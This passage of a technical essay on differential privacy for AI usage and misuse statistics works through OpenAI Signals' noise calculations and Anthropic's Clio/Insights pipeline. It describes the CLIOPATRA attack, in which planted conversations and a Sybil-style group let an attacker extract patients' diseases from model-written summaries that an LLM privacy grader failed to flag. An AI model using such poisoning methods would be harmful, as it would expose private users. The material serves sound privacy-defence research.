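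To protect people, a developer must add far more noise to a count of messages than to a count of accounts. An account whose owner sent 600 flagged messages adds 600 to the count of messages but only 1 to the count of accounts. The developer should therefore count accounts wherever that answers the question.

### Any twelve months in a row

Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*, proposed a compromise between protecting one event and protecting a person for life. Their "w-event privacy" protects everything a person does within any w consecutive releases. The publisher can achieve it by keeping the sum of the ε values for any w consecutive releases at or below the promised total. With quarterly reports, a window of four and a total of 1, each report can have ε = 0.25. A count of accounts then has noise with a standard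 deviation of 5.7, however long the series runs.

A budget for each calendar year gives weaker protection than one for every 12-month period. Suppose the developer allows itself ε = 1 a year and uses 0.7 in the last quarter of 2027 and 0.7 in the first quarter of 2028. Someone the software flagged in both quarters has a privacy loss of up to 1.4 within six months. In the worst case the total over 12 months is nearly 2, so a developer that budgets by calendar year but wants to promise 1 for any 12 months has to halve its yearly budget.

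Kellaris and colleagues also save budget by reprinting the last table when little has changed. The decision to reprint depends on private data, so it also needs noise, which uses half the budget. One of their schemes, with the same window and total, leaves 0.125 per quarter for publishing new tables. A developer that reprints the old table for two quarters can publish a new one in the third with 0.375, but then has to reprint that table for the next two. This suits misuse statistics poorly, because most editions would repeat an old table.

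The guarantee also covers only one window at a time, so a person whom the software flags in all 20 quarters of a five-year series has a total privacy loss of 5, not 1. Extending the window to cover an endless series would require infinite noise. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) gives each user a separate window and budget, which would let a developer protect some people for longer than others.

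### Capping what one account can add

None of these guarantees works for a count of messages unless the developer limits how many messages one person can add. The usual way to enforce this limit, called a contribution bound, is to group the records by account and count only a random selection from each, up to the limit.

Say 100 accounts in a small country send flagged messages in one month. Of these, 99 send 10 each and one sends 600, which makes 1,590. With ε = 1, the choice of cap has these effects:

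| Cap per account | Count after capping | Missing messages | Standard deviation of noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 590 | 14 | 590 |
| 200 | 1,190 | 400 | 283 | 490 |
| 600 | 1,590 | 0 | 849 | 849 |

No cap works well here. In a country with 100 times as many accounts of each kind, the cap of 600 would be easily the best, because it would add noise of only 849 to a count of 159,000 messages, while a cap of 10 would leave out 59,000 of them.

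Capping is worse than noise in one respect, because its error doesn't average out over many reports. Every report leaves out messages from the heaviest users, who may be the ones a misuse report is meant to cover. If the heavy user in the small country went from 600 flagged messages to 6,000, a figure capped at 200 messages per user wouldn't change.

The cap can also leak information. If the developer sets it to match the most active account, a cap of 600 reveals that somebody sent 600 messages. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, point out that choosing a cap by looking at the data cancels the formal guarantee, even if the risk seems small. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on advertising statistics, avoids this by using part of the privacy budget for a noisy estimate of how much people contribute and setting a new cap every day.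 *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) offers methods that come within a factor of two of the best choice when the categories are fixed. For a quarterly series, fixing the cap in advance seems better, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a change in the figures comes from the misuse or the cap.

#### People with several accounts

If privacy loss is capped at ε for each account, someone with five accounts has a cap of 5ε. Amin and colleagues at Google note that the people who care most about privacy often keep changing identifiers, so they may get the least protection. The same goes for a chatbot user who opens a separate account for embarrassing questions.

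The developer could try to link accounts through phone numbers, payment cards or devices, but it would then have to collect and keep more personal data to publish safer statistics. Even an ordinary cap on accounts requires the developer to keep an identifier attached to each record, which it might otherwise delete. I would rather a developer state plainly that it protects accounts than build a database of who is behind them.

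### Adding up the losses over five years

Suppose the developer publishes the number of flagged accounts every quarter for 20 quarters, and the same person may be in every report. The developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. With δ at one in a million, each report has ε = 0.53. Basic composition gives a total ε of 20 × 0.53 = 10.6 for the series.

Basic composition greatly overstates the loss because it assumes the worst case in every quarter. How much a report reveals about John's account depends on the noise that the developer happens to draw. In some quarters the published figure is a better fit for the data with John's account, and in others for the data without it. Over 20 quarters, these differences partly cancel out.

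Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a measure that takes this into account, called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Its parameter is rho (ρ), which the Census Bureau used for its 2020 budget. For Gaussian noise:

ρ = sensitivity² / (2 × variance of the noise)

The ρ values of releases about the same people simply add up, and the publisher converts the total to ε once, at the end:

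ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Here each report has ρ = 1/(2 × 100) = 0.005, so 20 reports together have ρ = 0.1. With δ at one in a million, that converts to ε = 0.1 + 2√(0.1 × 13.8) = 2.5, less than a quarter of what basic composition gives. The next table compares three ways to calculate ε, all with a standard deviation of 10.

| Quarterly reports | Gaussian, basic composition | Gaussian, with rho | Laplace, basic composition |
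|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 21.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Laplace noise is better for a short series, but Gaussian noise is better from the fifteenth report onward. The difference is still small after five years but substantial after ten.

The privacy loss ρ for a group grows with the square of the group's size. If a count includes all five of a person's accounts, that person's privacy loss is 25ρ, so they lose as much privacy in one quarter as a person with one account loses in 25 quarters. If each of Elena's 600 messages is protected with ρ = 0.005, the total for all her messages is 1,800, which is too high to protect her.

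These totals also leave out whatever the developer's analysts learn from the raw data while deciding what to publish. Amin and colleagues estimate that one analyst working normally can easily reach ε = 50 in a single session. If what the analysts learn influences which tables the developer publishes, the guarantee for those tables no longer covers everything readers can learn.

### Budgets for life, budgets that renew and guarantees that fade

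A lifetime budget limits the total privacy loss from everything the developer ever publishes about a person. It is the easiest of the three promises to understand, and the only one that stays the same however long someone uses the service. The budget eventually runs out, but with Gaussian noise, the standard deviation needed for each report grows more slowly than the number of reports planned. If the total ρ is 0.1, each of 20 quarterly reports needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. For 100 reports, which would take 25 years, the standard deviation rises to 22.

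For a series with no planned end, the developer could count each account in at most 20 reports and then leave it out of all later ones. The guarantee would then hold permanently, but the figures would gradually omit the longest-standing users.

With an annual budget that renews, a developer can keep publishing reports indefinitely without increasing the noise. This suits events that rarely happen twice to the same person. But for someone who is in every report, the annual figure is as misleading as Apple's daily one. With ρ = 0.02 a year, the developer could advertise ε = 1.1, while the loss over ten years is ε = 3.5. Amin and colleagues object that calling a shorter period the unit of privacy doesn't change what happens to people when the data are released. A developer that renews its budget should at least publish the five-year and ten-year totals next to the annual one.

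The third option is a guarantee that weakens as data get older. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (Andersson, Pagh and colleagues, 2024) allows a privacy loss of ε × g(d) for an event d steps ago, where the function g never decreases. The simplest method adds new Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every running total. With ε = 0.1 and quarterly reports, the loss for one ban grows by 0.1 per report, to 0.4 after a year and 2 after five years. The paper's better method makes the loss grow only with the logarithm of the event's age.

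If the privacy guarantee fades over time, the largest error in a series of n releases grows like log n, instead of the (log n)² that a permanent guarantee without a δ requires. The argument for fading is much less convincing for misuse statistics than for web browsing, where a visit a minute ago is often more sensitive than one last week. A conversation about suicide at 17 may matter more to someone when they are looking for a job at 22 than it did at the time. A quarterly publisher also has little to gain from fading, since adding up noisy quarterly counts protects each ban permanently with modest noise.

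### Counting accounts that can leave the count

Suppose the developer publishes how many accounts are currently banned. A successful appeal takes an account out of this count, and a new ban puts it back in. If accounts never left the count, each would change it once, and the methods for running totals would work as before. But an account that enters or leaves the count ten times changes it ten times, and the noise has to hide all ten changes.

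The problem remains even if the developer protects only single records. Suppose an account's records are ban, reversal, ban, reversal, and the developer counts an account as banned while it has more bans than reversals. Without the first ban, the account would never have more bans than reversals, so that one record changes the count in every period when the account was counted as banned.

Jain, Kalemaj and colleagues (2023) proved in *Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy* how much this reduces accuracy. When a new figure is published after each of T updates, the worst-case error must grow at least like T^(1/4) if the guarantee protects single records, and like T^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if it protects everything about an account. For a million updates, these rates give errors of about 32 and 100, before accounting for constants and ε. If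 accounts can only join and never leave, the error grows only like a power of log T.

The worst case arises only when accounts switch back and forth very often. Jain and colleagues call the largest number of switches by any account the "flippancy" of the series, and give a method whose error grows with the square root of the flippancy. The method limits how many switches it counts per account and ignores any beyond that. It can estimate a suitable limit privately as the series goes on.

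*Improved Accuracy for Private Continual Cardinality Estimation in Fully Dynamic Streams* (Andersson, Jain and Sivakumar, 2026) replaces the binary tree with the square-root factorization, which reduces the error by a factor of about four. The table gives the standard deviation of the noisiest figure when a developer uses this approach to publish the number of banned accounts, with a total ρ of 0.1 for each account over five years.

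| Most switches per account | 20 quarterly reports | 1,826 daily reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reversals) | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 3 (ban, reversal, new ban) | 7.8 | 13 |
| 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Any number, with separate noise on each figure | 10 | 96 |

The lower bounds matter little for a quarterly report, because adding separate Gaussian noise to each of 20 figures requires a standard deviation of 10 and works however often accounts come and go. A daily dashboard needs a limit on how many times each account can come or go, and a limit of three would probably be enough for nearly everyone.

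Aamand, Chen and Silwal (2026), in *Skirting Additive Error Barriers for Private Turnstile Streams*, avoid the T^(1/4) bound by allowing the answer to be off by a multiplicative factor as well as an added amount. Both kinds of error then grow only like powers of log T, but the factor can grow like (log T)², which is about 400 for a million updates if the logarithm is to base 2 and constants are ignored. A count that could be wrong by such a factor is no use in a transparency report. The method also protects only single records, and related work rules out an equally good result for whole accounts. If only additive error is allowed, the true limit for single records lies somewhere between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3), but nobody yet knows where.

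If a developer reviews appeals in a queue, one extra appeal may push every later one back a place, so a single person's decision to appeal changes many entries in the series. Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation*, show that standard methods for running totals don't hide such a shift well, and give one that does, whose error still grows only like a power of log T. They tested it on simulated series of 10,000 steps, with an attacker who tried to tell whether one extra person had joined at the start. To keep the attacker's guesses to about 55% correct, two standard methods needed three and nine times as much error as the new one.

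## How OpenAI adds noise to its quarterly ChatGPT statistics

OpenAI Signals is a public dataset on what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI released the first files with *Signals data* (2026) on 20 February 2026, covering each month from July 2024 to December 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues released version 3.0 on 26 October (*Download data and methodology*, 2026), and the figures now run to September 2026.

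The calculation below comes from the data dictionary for version 1.0. Version 3.0 has its own dictionary, so OpenAI may have changed the parameters since.

### Which messages count

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not business accounts or the coding agent Codex. An earlier description of the method, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, lists further exclusions: users who say they are under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI has deactivated or banned. Signals therefore leaves out most of the people counted in the ban figures of a misuse report.

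For each month in version 1.0, OpenAI drew 100,000 messages at random. A language model removed names and other identifying details, and OpenAI separated each message from its account. A second model, gpt-5-mini, then assigned labels, such as the topic and whether the message was for work, and no researcher read the messages.

The classifier sorted messages into 24 detailed topics, which OpenAI merged into seven for publication. A message about a failing marriage would count as "Self-expression", along with greetings and role-playing games, so even someone who detected one message in the tables would learn little about what it said.

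### How much one message can change

A message can count in many tables at once. A message from India, for example, counts in the worldwide table of topics, the Indian table of topics, and the tables by age group. OpenAI lists 24 sets of figures and assumes that one message can enter at most 21 of them, because no message comes from both India and the United States. This assumption is slightly cautious, since by OpenAI's list a message from India can enter at most 20 sets and one from the United States at most 15.

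Within each set, a message falls into a single cell. It also carries a weight, which corrects for uneven sampling across the days of the month and is never above 1.5. With Gaussian noise, the sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

√(21 × 1.5²) = 6.87

OpenAI promises ε = 2 and δ = 1/N for all 24 sets together, where N is the number of messages eligible users sent in the period. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, or about 79 billion a month. Signals excludes some of the users who sent them, so 75 billion is a reasonable round figure for N.

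### The adjustment for sampling

At that volume, OpenAI samples one message in 750,000. Sampling protects messages before OpenAI adds any noise, because it leaves almost all of them out of the data. OpenAI adds less noise because of this effect, called privacy amplification by sampling, relying on a theorem that Li and colleagues published in 2012.

The theorem gives the formula used earlier for combining sampling with noise, and it follows from a short calculation. Suppose the noise limits the factor by which a sampled message can make any result more likely to e^ε′. The message is in the sample with probability s and has no effect otherwise. Leaving δ aside, its overall effect on the probability of a result is at most a factor of

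(1 − s) + s × e^ε′ = 1 + s(e^ε′ − 1)

OpenAI wants this to equal e², so it solves for ε′:

ε′ = ln(1 + (e² − 1)/s) = ln(1 + 6.389 × 750,000) = 15.4

The corresponding δ′ is δ/s, which is 1 in 100,000 whatever the volume. OpenAI needs noise that protects a sampled message at these two much weaker parameters.

The formula for Gaussian noise given earlier works only for ε below 1, so OpenAI uses an exact condition. Here Δ is the sensitivity, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x:

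Φ(Δ/2σ − ε′σ/Δ) − e^ε′ × Φ(−Δ/2σ − ε′σ/Δ) ≤ δ′

At σ = 2.44, the left side is 0.0000254 − 0.0000155 = 0.0000099, just under the permitted 0.00001. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.4 messages in each cell. Doubling or halving the volume N changes this estimate by less than 0.1.

### Protection that depends on a secret

If somebody knows that a message is in the sample, ε for that message rises from 2 to 15.4. Under the formula, the message could then make a result up to 4.8 million times more likely. Most of the protection in Signals comes from people outside OpenAI not knowing which messages it sampled.

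The noise still hides a sampled message well in any single cell, where the message changes the count by at most 1.5. Combining the tables weakens that protection. Suppose an attacker knew every other message in the sample, had the noisy counts from all 21 sets, and initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular message was included. If that message had the highest weight, the attacker could tell whether it was in the sample with about 92% accuracy. A real reader has much less information, because OpenAI publishes shares and ranks rather than counts, and rounds the shares to three decimal places.

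Two details of the sampling and labelling could weaken even the official guarantee.

The theorem assumes that OpenAI decides separately whether to include each message. If OpenAI instead draws exactly 100,000 messages, including one means leaving out another, so up to twice as many cells change. The noise would then have to be about 1.4 times as large to give the same guarantee.

The classifier also reads up to ten earlier messages in the conversation for context. Removing one message could therefore change the labels of the ten that follow it, which the sensitivity of 6.87 doesn't account for. This rarely matters, since the chance that OpenAI samples any of these eleven messages is about 1 in 68,000.

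### What would it cost to do without the secret?

OpenAI could guarantee ε = 2 for a message even if everyone knew it was in the sample. With δ still at one in 75 billion, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 22 messages instead of 2.4. The next table shows how many percentage points this noise would move a published share near 50%, compared with the sampling error.

| Sampled messages in the group | Sampling error | Current noise | Noise without the secret |
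|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 15 |

The extra noise would make no visible difference to the worldwide monthly figures, because OpenAI rounds those shares to the nearest 0.1 percentage point, which is 100 messages in a sample of 100,000.

The error would be much larger for small groups. A country that sends one in every 3,000 messages contributes only about 100 to a quarter's sample, and an error of 15 points would make its figures useless. A sample ten times as large would mostly solve this, because it would include about 1,000 of the country's messages and reduce the error from the noise to 1.5 points. OpenAI would have to classify ten times as many messages, but its privacy guarantee would no longer depend on keeping the sample secret.

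### What the promise means for a person

OpenAI's descriptions of the guarantee don't all match. In the dictionary, OpenAI promises to protect a message. In its earlier description of the method, it promises that the presence or absence of "any single individual (or small group)" won't meaningfully change the results. In its launch report, OpenAI (2026) went further, writing that the noise would guarantee that the underlying data "cannot be reverse-engineered".

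The calculation supports only the promise about messages. For Elena, who sends 600 messages a month, group privacy multiplies the ε of 2 by 600, giving 1,200, which is too large to guarantee any privacy.

But multiplying this way greatly overstates her risk, because it ignores how unlikely OpenAI is to sample her messages. The table shows the chance that at least one of a user's messages enters the sample, assuming 75 billion messages every month.

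| Messages a month | Chance in one month | Chance in 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 600 | 0.08% | 2.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.8% | 19% |

The chances were higher in the early months, when people used ChatGPT less. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024. At that volume, Elena's chance is about 1 in 225 a month instead of 1 in 1,250.

These chances lead to a better guarantee for her. In a month with 75 billion messages, the probability that OpenAI samples two or more of hers is about 1 in 3 million, which can count towards δ. In every other case it samples one message or none, so the earlier formula applies with s = 1/1,250:

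ln(1 + (e^15.4 − 1)/1,250) ≈ 8.3

An ε of 8.3 is still weak, since her month of messages could make a result about 3,800 times more likely. But that is the worst case, and in 1,249 months out of 1,250 the data contains nothing she wrote. OpenAI could reasonably tell users that Signals is very unlikely to reveal anything about them, but it shouldn't say that the mathematical guarantee of ε = 2 applies to a whole person.

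The guarantee also covers only one month at a time, and Elena adds new messages every month.

### When old months appear in new versions

Version 3.0 still includes the months from July 2024 to December 2025 that OpenAI first published in February. The dictionary for version 1.0 doesn't explain what happens to old months in later versions. There are three main possibilities, which would have very different effects on a message from March 2025, for example.

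OpenAI could copy the old figures unchanged into each new version. Readers would then learn nothing new about that message, and its ε would stay at 2 no matter how many versions OpenAI publishes.

OpenAI could draw a new sample of the old month and add new noise. Basic composition would put the limit on total privacy loss at 6 after three versions. The true limit is much lower, because OpenAI is extremely unlikely to draw any given message twice. The chance of drawing it at least once is about 3 in 750,000, which gives a limit of ln(1 + 3 × 6.389) = 3.0.

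OpenAI could instead keep the old sample and add new noise. A message in the first version would then also be in the second and third. Keeping the sample secret protects that message only once, and a reader can reduce the noise by averaging the versions. Basic composition doesn't apply here because it requires independent random choices for each release.

| Treatment of old months | ε after 3 versions | ε after 20 versions |
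|---|---|---|
| Same figures | 2 | 2 |
| New sample, new noise | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Same sample, new noise | 18.5 | 119 |

The table assumes that every version repeats the original 24 sets of figures with the original amount of noise. In each case δ stays below one in a billion.

New samples work well here because the attacker, unlike the administrator in the example of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, doesn't know what is in them.

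Copying the old figures is the safest choice and the simplest to explain. Its one drawback is that a message still counts toward the published figures after its author deletes the conversation. A new sample drawn with the same exclusions would exclude the deleted message.

### New tables about old messages

Even if OpenAI copies every old figure, it has published new breakdowns of months that version 1.0 already covered. That version ranked countries by use per person over all of 2025. In May, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gave separate ranks for the last quarter of 2025. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) added data for each country, including how much the share of messages from people aged 35 and over had changed since the second quarter of 2025. The US regional figures in version 3.0 combine messages from January 2025 to September 2026.

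A message from 2025 can therefore count in tables outside the original 24 sets, which had already used the whole ε of 2. If OpenAI made six more tables from the same sample with the same amount of noise, and one message could enter all six, ε would rise to about 4.6. OpenAI could have kept ε at 2 by planning for 27 sets from the start, with noise of 2.8 messages instead of 2.4, but it can't add that noise to figures people have already downloaded.

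The rule for choosing which countries to show can also reveal information about users' messages. In February, OpenAI limited the ranking to countries with at least 5 million inhabitants, a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's messages. It now leaves out countries with "insufficient data". If that decision depends on an exact count of sampled messages, a country's appearance in a new version reveals that its count has crossed the threshold for inclusion. OpenAI can avoid this by adding noise to the count before deciding.

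Other Signals figures come from data outside the monthly sample of messages. For *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026), OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of users who had joined since mid-October 2025 and measured how their use changed over time. It also counted weekly active users by region and language.

The calculation for messages doesn't cover these figures, and OpenAI gives no ε for them. Each eligible new user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however little they wrote, and the sample covered months of their activity rather than one message. The risk is probably small because the published charts are broad. For example, the chart of the fastest-growing languages includes only those with at least a million active users. But a guarantee for these figures would have to protect a person's whole record, and its ε would be added to the ε from the message tables in that person's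 total.

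## Publishing summaries of what conversations are about

OpenAI's Signals sorts messages into topics that its staff listed in advance. A fixed list can't reveal uses that nobody expected, so some developers instead have a language model group similar conversations and write a label for each group. Free-text labels are more informative, but they are harder to protect than counts because a label can contain a private fact.

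Suppose 60 people ask a chatbot for advice about debt, and one of them is a judge in Malta. A table row that reads "Debt advice: 60" reveals nothing about the judge. But a model that has read the conversations might write "Advising people with debts, including a judge in Malta". Adding noise to the count or requiring a minimum group size of 50 doesn't help, because the description itself mentions the judge. If the judge's conversation isn't in the next quarter's data, that detail will probably disappear, so readers may also learn when the judge stopped asking.

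Labels are also hard to protect with a formal privacy guarantee. One account can change a count by at most 1, but it could change any word in a label, and there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a sentence.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often such summaries repeat identifying text. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped the conversations by topic. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they exposed a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

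Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like a contact detail. No planted strings got through, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings themselves, which makes this result less reassuring. Mehta notes that such rules also miss identifying descriptions like "a judge in Malta".

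### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic's tool for this kind of analysis is Anthropic Insights, which it called Clio until 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original version, which works in five stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation in a random sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
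2. Software turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard method called k-means then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system discards groups that have too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model writes a name and a two-sentence description for each remaining group. It sees 50 random answers from the group and 50 similar answers from outside it, and its instructions again rule out private information.
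5. Another model grades each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A grade of 3, which means that the text might narrow the person down to a few thousand people, is good enough. The system removes groups that score lower.

Only the third stage is a fixed rule. The first, fourth and fifth depend on a model following its instructions. Tamkin and colleagues write that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to rich descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection.

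They tested these layers on 5,000 conversations in November 2024, using the grading model to measure how much private information remained. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, and the share fell to about 1.5% after the first stage. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4.

This first check was useful but limited. The grader was itself a language model, though it was right on 98% of a test set of 1,237 examples. The test may also have covered few groups. If each group held 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, 5,000 conversations would make only 50 groups. Finding no private descriptions among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The test also did not include anyone trying to make the system leak private information.

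Anthropic's safety staff also use the tool to find coordinated misuse. For that purpose they switch off the minimum sizes and the final grading, and they can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic can't safely publish descriptions from those runs unless it applies the missing protections first.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has used the tool repeatedly for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. The first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched conversations to job tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. It treated each task as a group, so the tool's minimum group sizes still applied. Using O\*NET's task labels avoids the main danger of free text, because the labels were written before the conversations took place.

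In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of geographic analysis as one of the tool's safeguards. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared countries that had at least 200 conversations in a random sample of one million. Anthropic's documentation for that edition, reposted by the data-sharing site Baselight, gives a minimum of 100 for each US state.

These minimums apply to whole places, so small cells within a place need their own protection. If a country has exactly 200 sampled conversations and the table divides them among 3,000 job tasks, most tasks will have none and many of the others will have one. The documentation describes a "not_classified" value for data that Anthropic either filtered out for privacy or couldn't classify. Combining the two makes it harder to recover a withheld cell by subtraction.

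The minimums of 200 and 100 may be meant more to ensure reliability than to protect privacy. Anthropic applies them after it has compiled the raw counts. With 200 conversations, the estimated share for a task that accounts for 10% of a country's use has a standard error of about two percentage points, so readers could learn little from a smaller sample about how people there use Claude.

Later editions added more detail. In the fourth report, Anthropic (2026) added five dimensions of use and breakdowns by region within countries. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for that report describes a file covering one week in November 2025, with a row for each combination of place, category and measure. The fifth report covered February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research* page.

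In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the seven-day samples with daily sampling. Under the old schedule, someone who used Claude only between two sampling weeks couldn't be in the data. Now any day's conversations can be sampled, and a regular user is more likely to appear in several editions.

The June edition also linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, with up to 20 sessions per person. Anthropic says it used privacy-preserving methods to link them. But a guarantee that covers only a single conversation would be too weak when so many sessions are linked to one person.

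### An attack with planted conversations

A minimum group size protects someone only if the other conversations in the group come from accounts the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who opens enough accounts could supply nearly all the conversations in a group. The group would then pass the minimum even though it contained only one real user.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They used 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. They ran a test for each of 100 invented patients, adding a synthetic conversation about the patient's symptoms and disease, plus the attacker's planted conversations.

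The attacker tried to learn a patient's disease from the published descriptions. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and knew which models the system used and its minimum group size of 50. The next table shows the results for an attacker who named a disease only when a description seemed to reveal it. The last column shows how often a language model guessed correctly for the same patients without seeing the descriptions.

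| Models in the copy | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease | Correct | Correct without the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The headline result comes from the copy that used Qwen models, where the attack extracted medical histories in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the instructions, the extraction rate was 17%. Even an attack that usually fails is dangerous if the histories it does extract are almost always correct. The Claude models tested were Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

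The attack works less often when the system analyses more conversations, because the planted ones are less likely to end up in the same group as the target's. In another set of tests with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could name the disease for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every disease the attacker named was still correct. The 2% figure is based on only two patients out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

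Annamalai and colleagues tested the final grading stage separately. Across the four sets of models, they gave the grader 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted the disease. It rejected none and gave the top score to more than half, often on the grounds that the text contained no names or places. This is a serious weakness, because the grader is supposed to catch what the earlier stages miss.

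The attacker already knew whom the description was about, so a disease could be linked to that person even without a name attached, although the models' instructions didn't explicitly exclude diseases. Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on synthetic conversations that contained a company's name and a secret key for an online service. With Claude models, they recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. These conversations were unusually easy to attack, however, because each included a request for the key to appear unchanged.

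### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the results of a pilot in which three outside teams designed their own studies of Claude's users. The teams came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned only descriptions and counts.

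Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff read every group description before sharing it, as part of the privacy checks. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, partly to avoid revealing how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic then asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the data. It gave the lab two weeks, the descriptions it was about to publish, $1,000 in Claude credits and a document listing four kinds of harm:

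- linking a particular person to their use of Claude;
- learning a sensitive fact about a particular person;
- learning something about a small, recognisable group;
- linking an organisation to an activity it hasn't made public.

The lab did not reidentify anyone and found none of the other harms on the list, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach, since the lab couldn't connect the project to any particular user. It still plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

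This is good evidence that an outsider who only reads the published descriptions would struggle to identify anyone. But the lab received finished data, so it couldn't test what would happen if someone had planted conversations beforehand.

#### Why Anthropic discounts planted conversations

Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible, but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be sampled, form a large enough group and get past automated and human review.

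Random sampling is the biggest obstacle to this attack. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000 and requires 50 for each group. An attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and each of the target's conversations would have only a 0.1% chance of being sampled. If the attack then works 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations, its overall chance of success is 1 in 50,000. If the target has discussed their illness in 100 conversations, the chance is closer to 1 in 500. The real chances are probably lower, because the attacker can't control how many planted conversations are sampled.

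Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic considered the wrong attacker. Outside researchers who are given access, and perhaps people they know, can learn a study's design in advance, and publishing the descriptions gives them a reason to plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's protection rests mainly on the difficulty of inserting perhaps millions of conversations, and they cite Anthropic's own misuse report as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

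Anthropic seems right that an attack on one chosen person would probably fail. But keeping sampling dates secret protects a one-off study better than a regular publication. The Economic Index now samples conversations every day, so an attacker doesn't need to guess when to start. Many of its questions also stay the same between editions. Sampling and review still make an attack difficult, but raising the minimum group size from 50 to 500 would only require the attacker to plant ten times as many conversations.

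#### Why Anthropic discounts combined studies

Anthropic also argues that combining several studies wouldn't help an attacker much, because each one draws its own random sample from its own period. Even if two studies covered the same period and each sampled one conversation in 1,000, the chance that both included a given conversation would be one in a million.

The argument is weaker for heavy users, who are more likely to be in both studies. Appearing in both reveals nothing by itself, because the descriptions don't show which conversations came from the same person. It becomes a problem if a researcher follows people over time, since each new table is then about the same group. Anthropic says it would reconsider its position if it ran several studies on one sample or supported this kind of longitudinal research. Repeating the Economic Index survey with the same respondents would raise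 this problem.

If readers work out a withheld count by elimination, Anthropic considers this a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms on its list. That makes sense for a harmless category, but a developer still has to check what else readers know about the people in it.

### Summaries written only from released keywords

Researchers at Google have shown that summaries can have a formal privacy guarantee if the model that writes them is never given the conversations. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy to choose keywords for each group of conversations, then has a model write the summary from those keywords alone. The summary reveals nothing more about the conversations than the keywords do, whatever the model does with them.

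The system, Urania, starts like Clio by turning each conversation into a short summary and then into numbers. After that, it uses part of the privacy budget at each of three steps:

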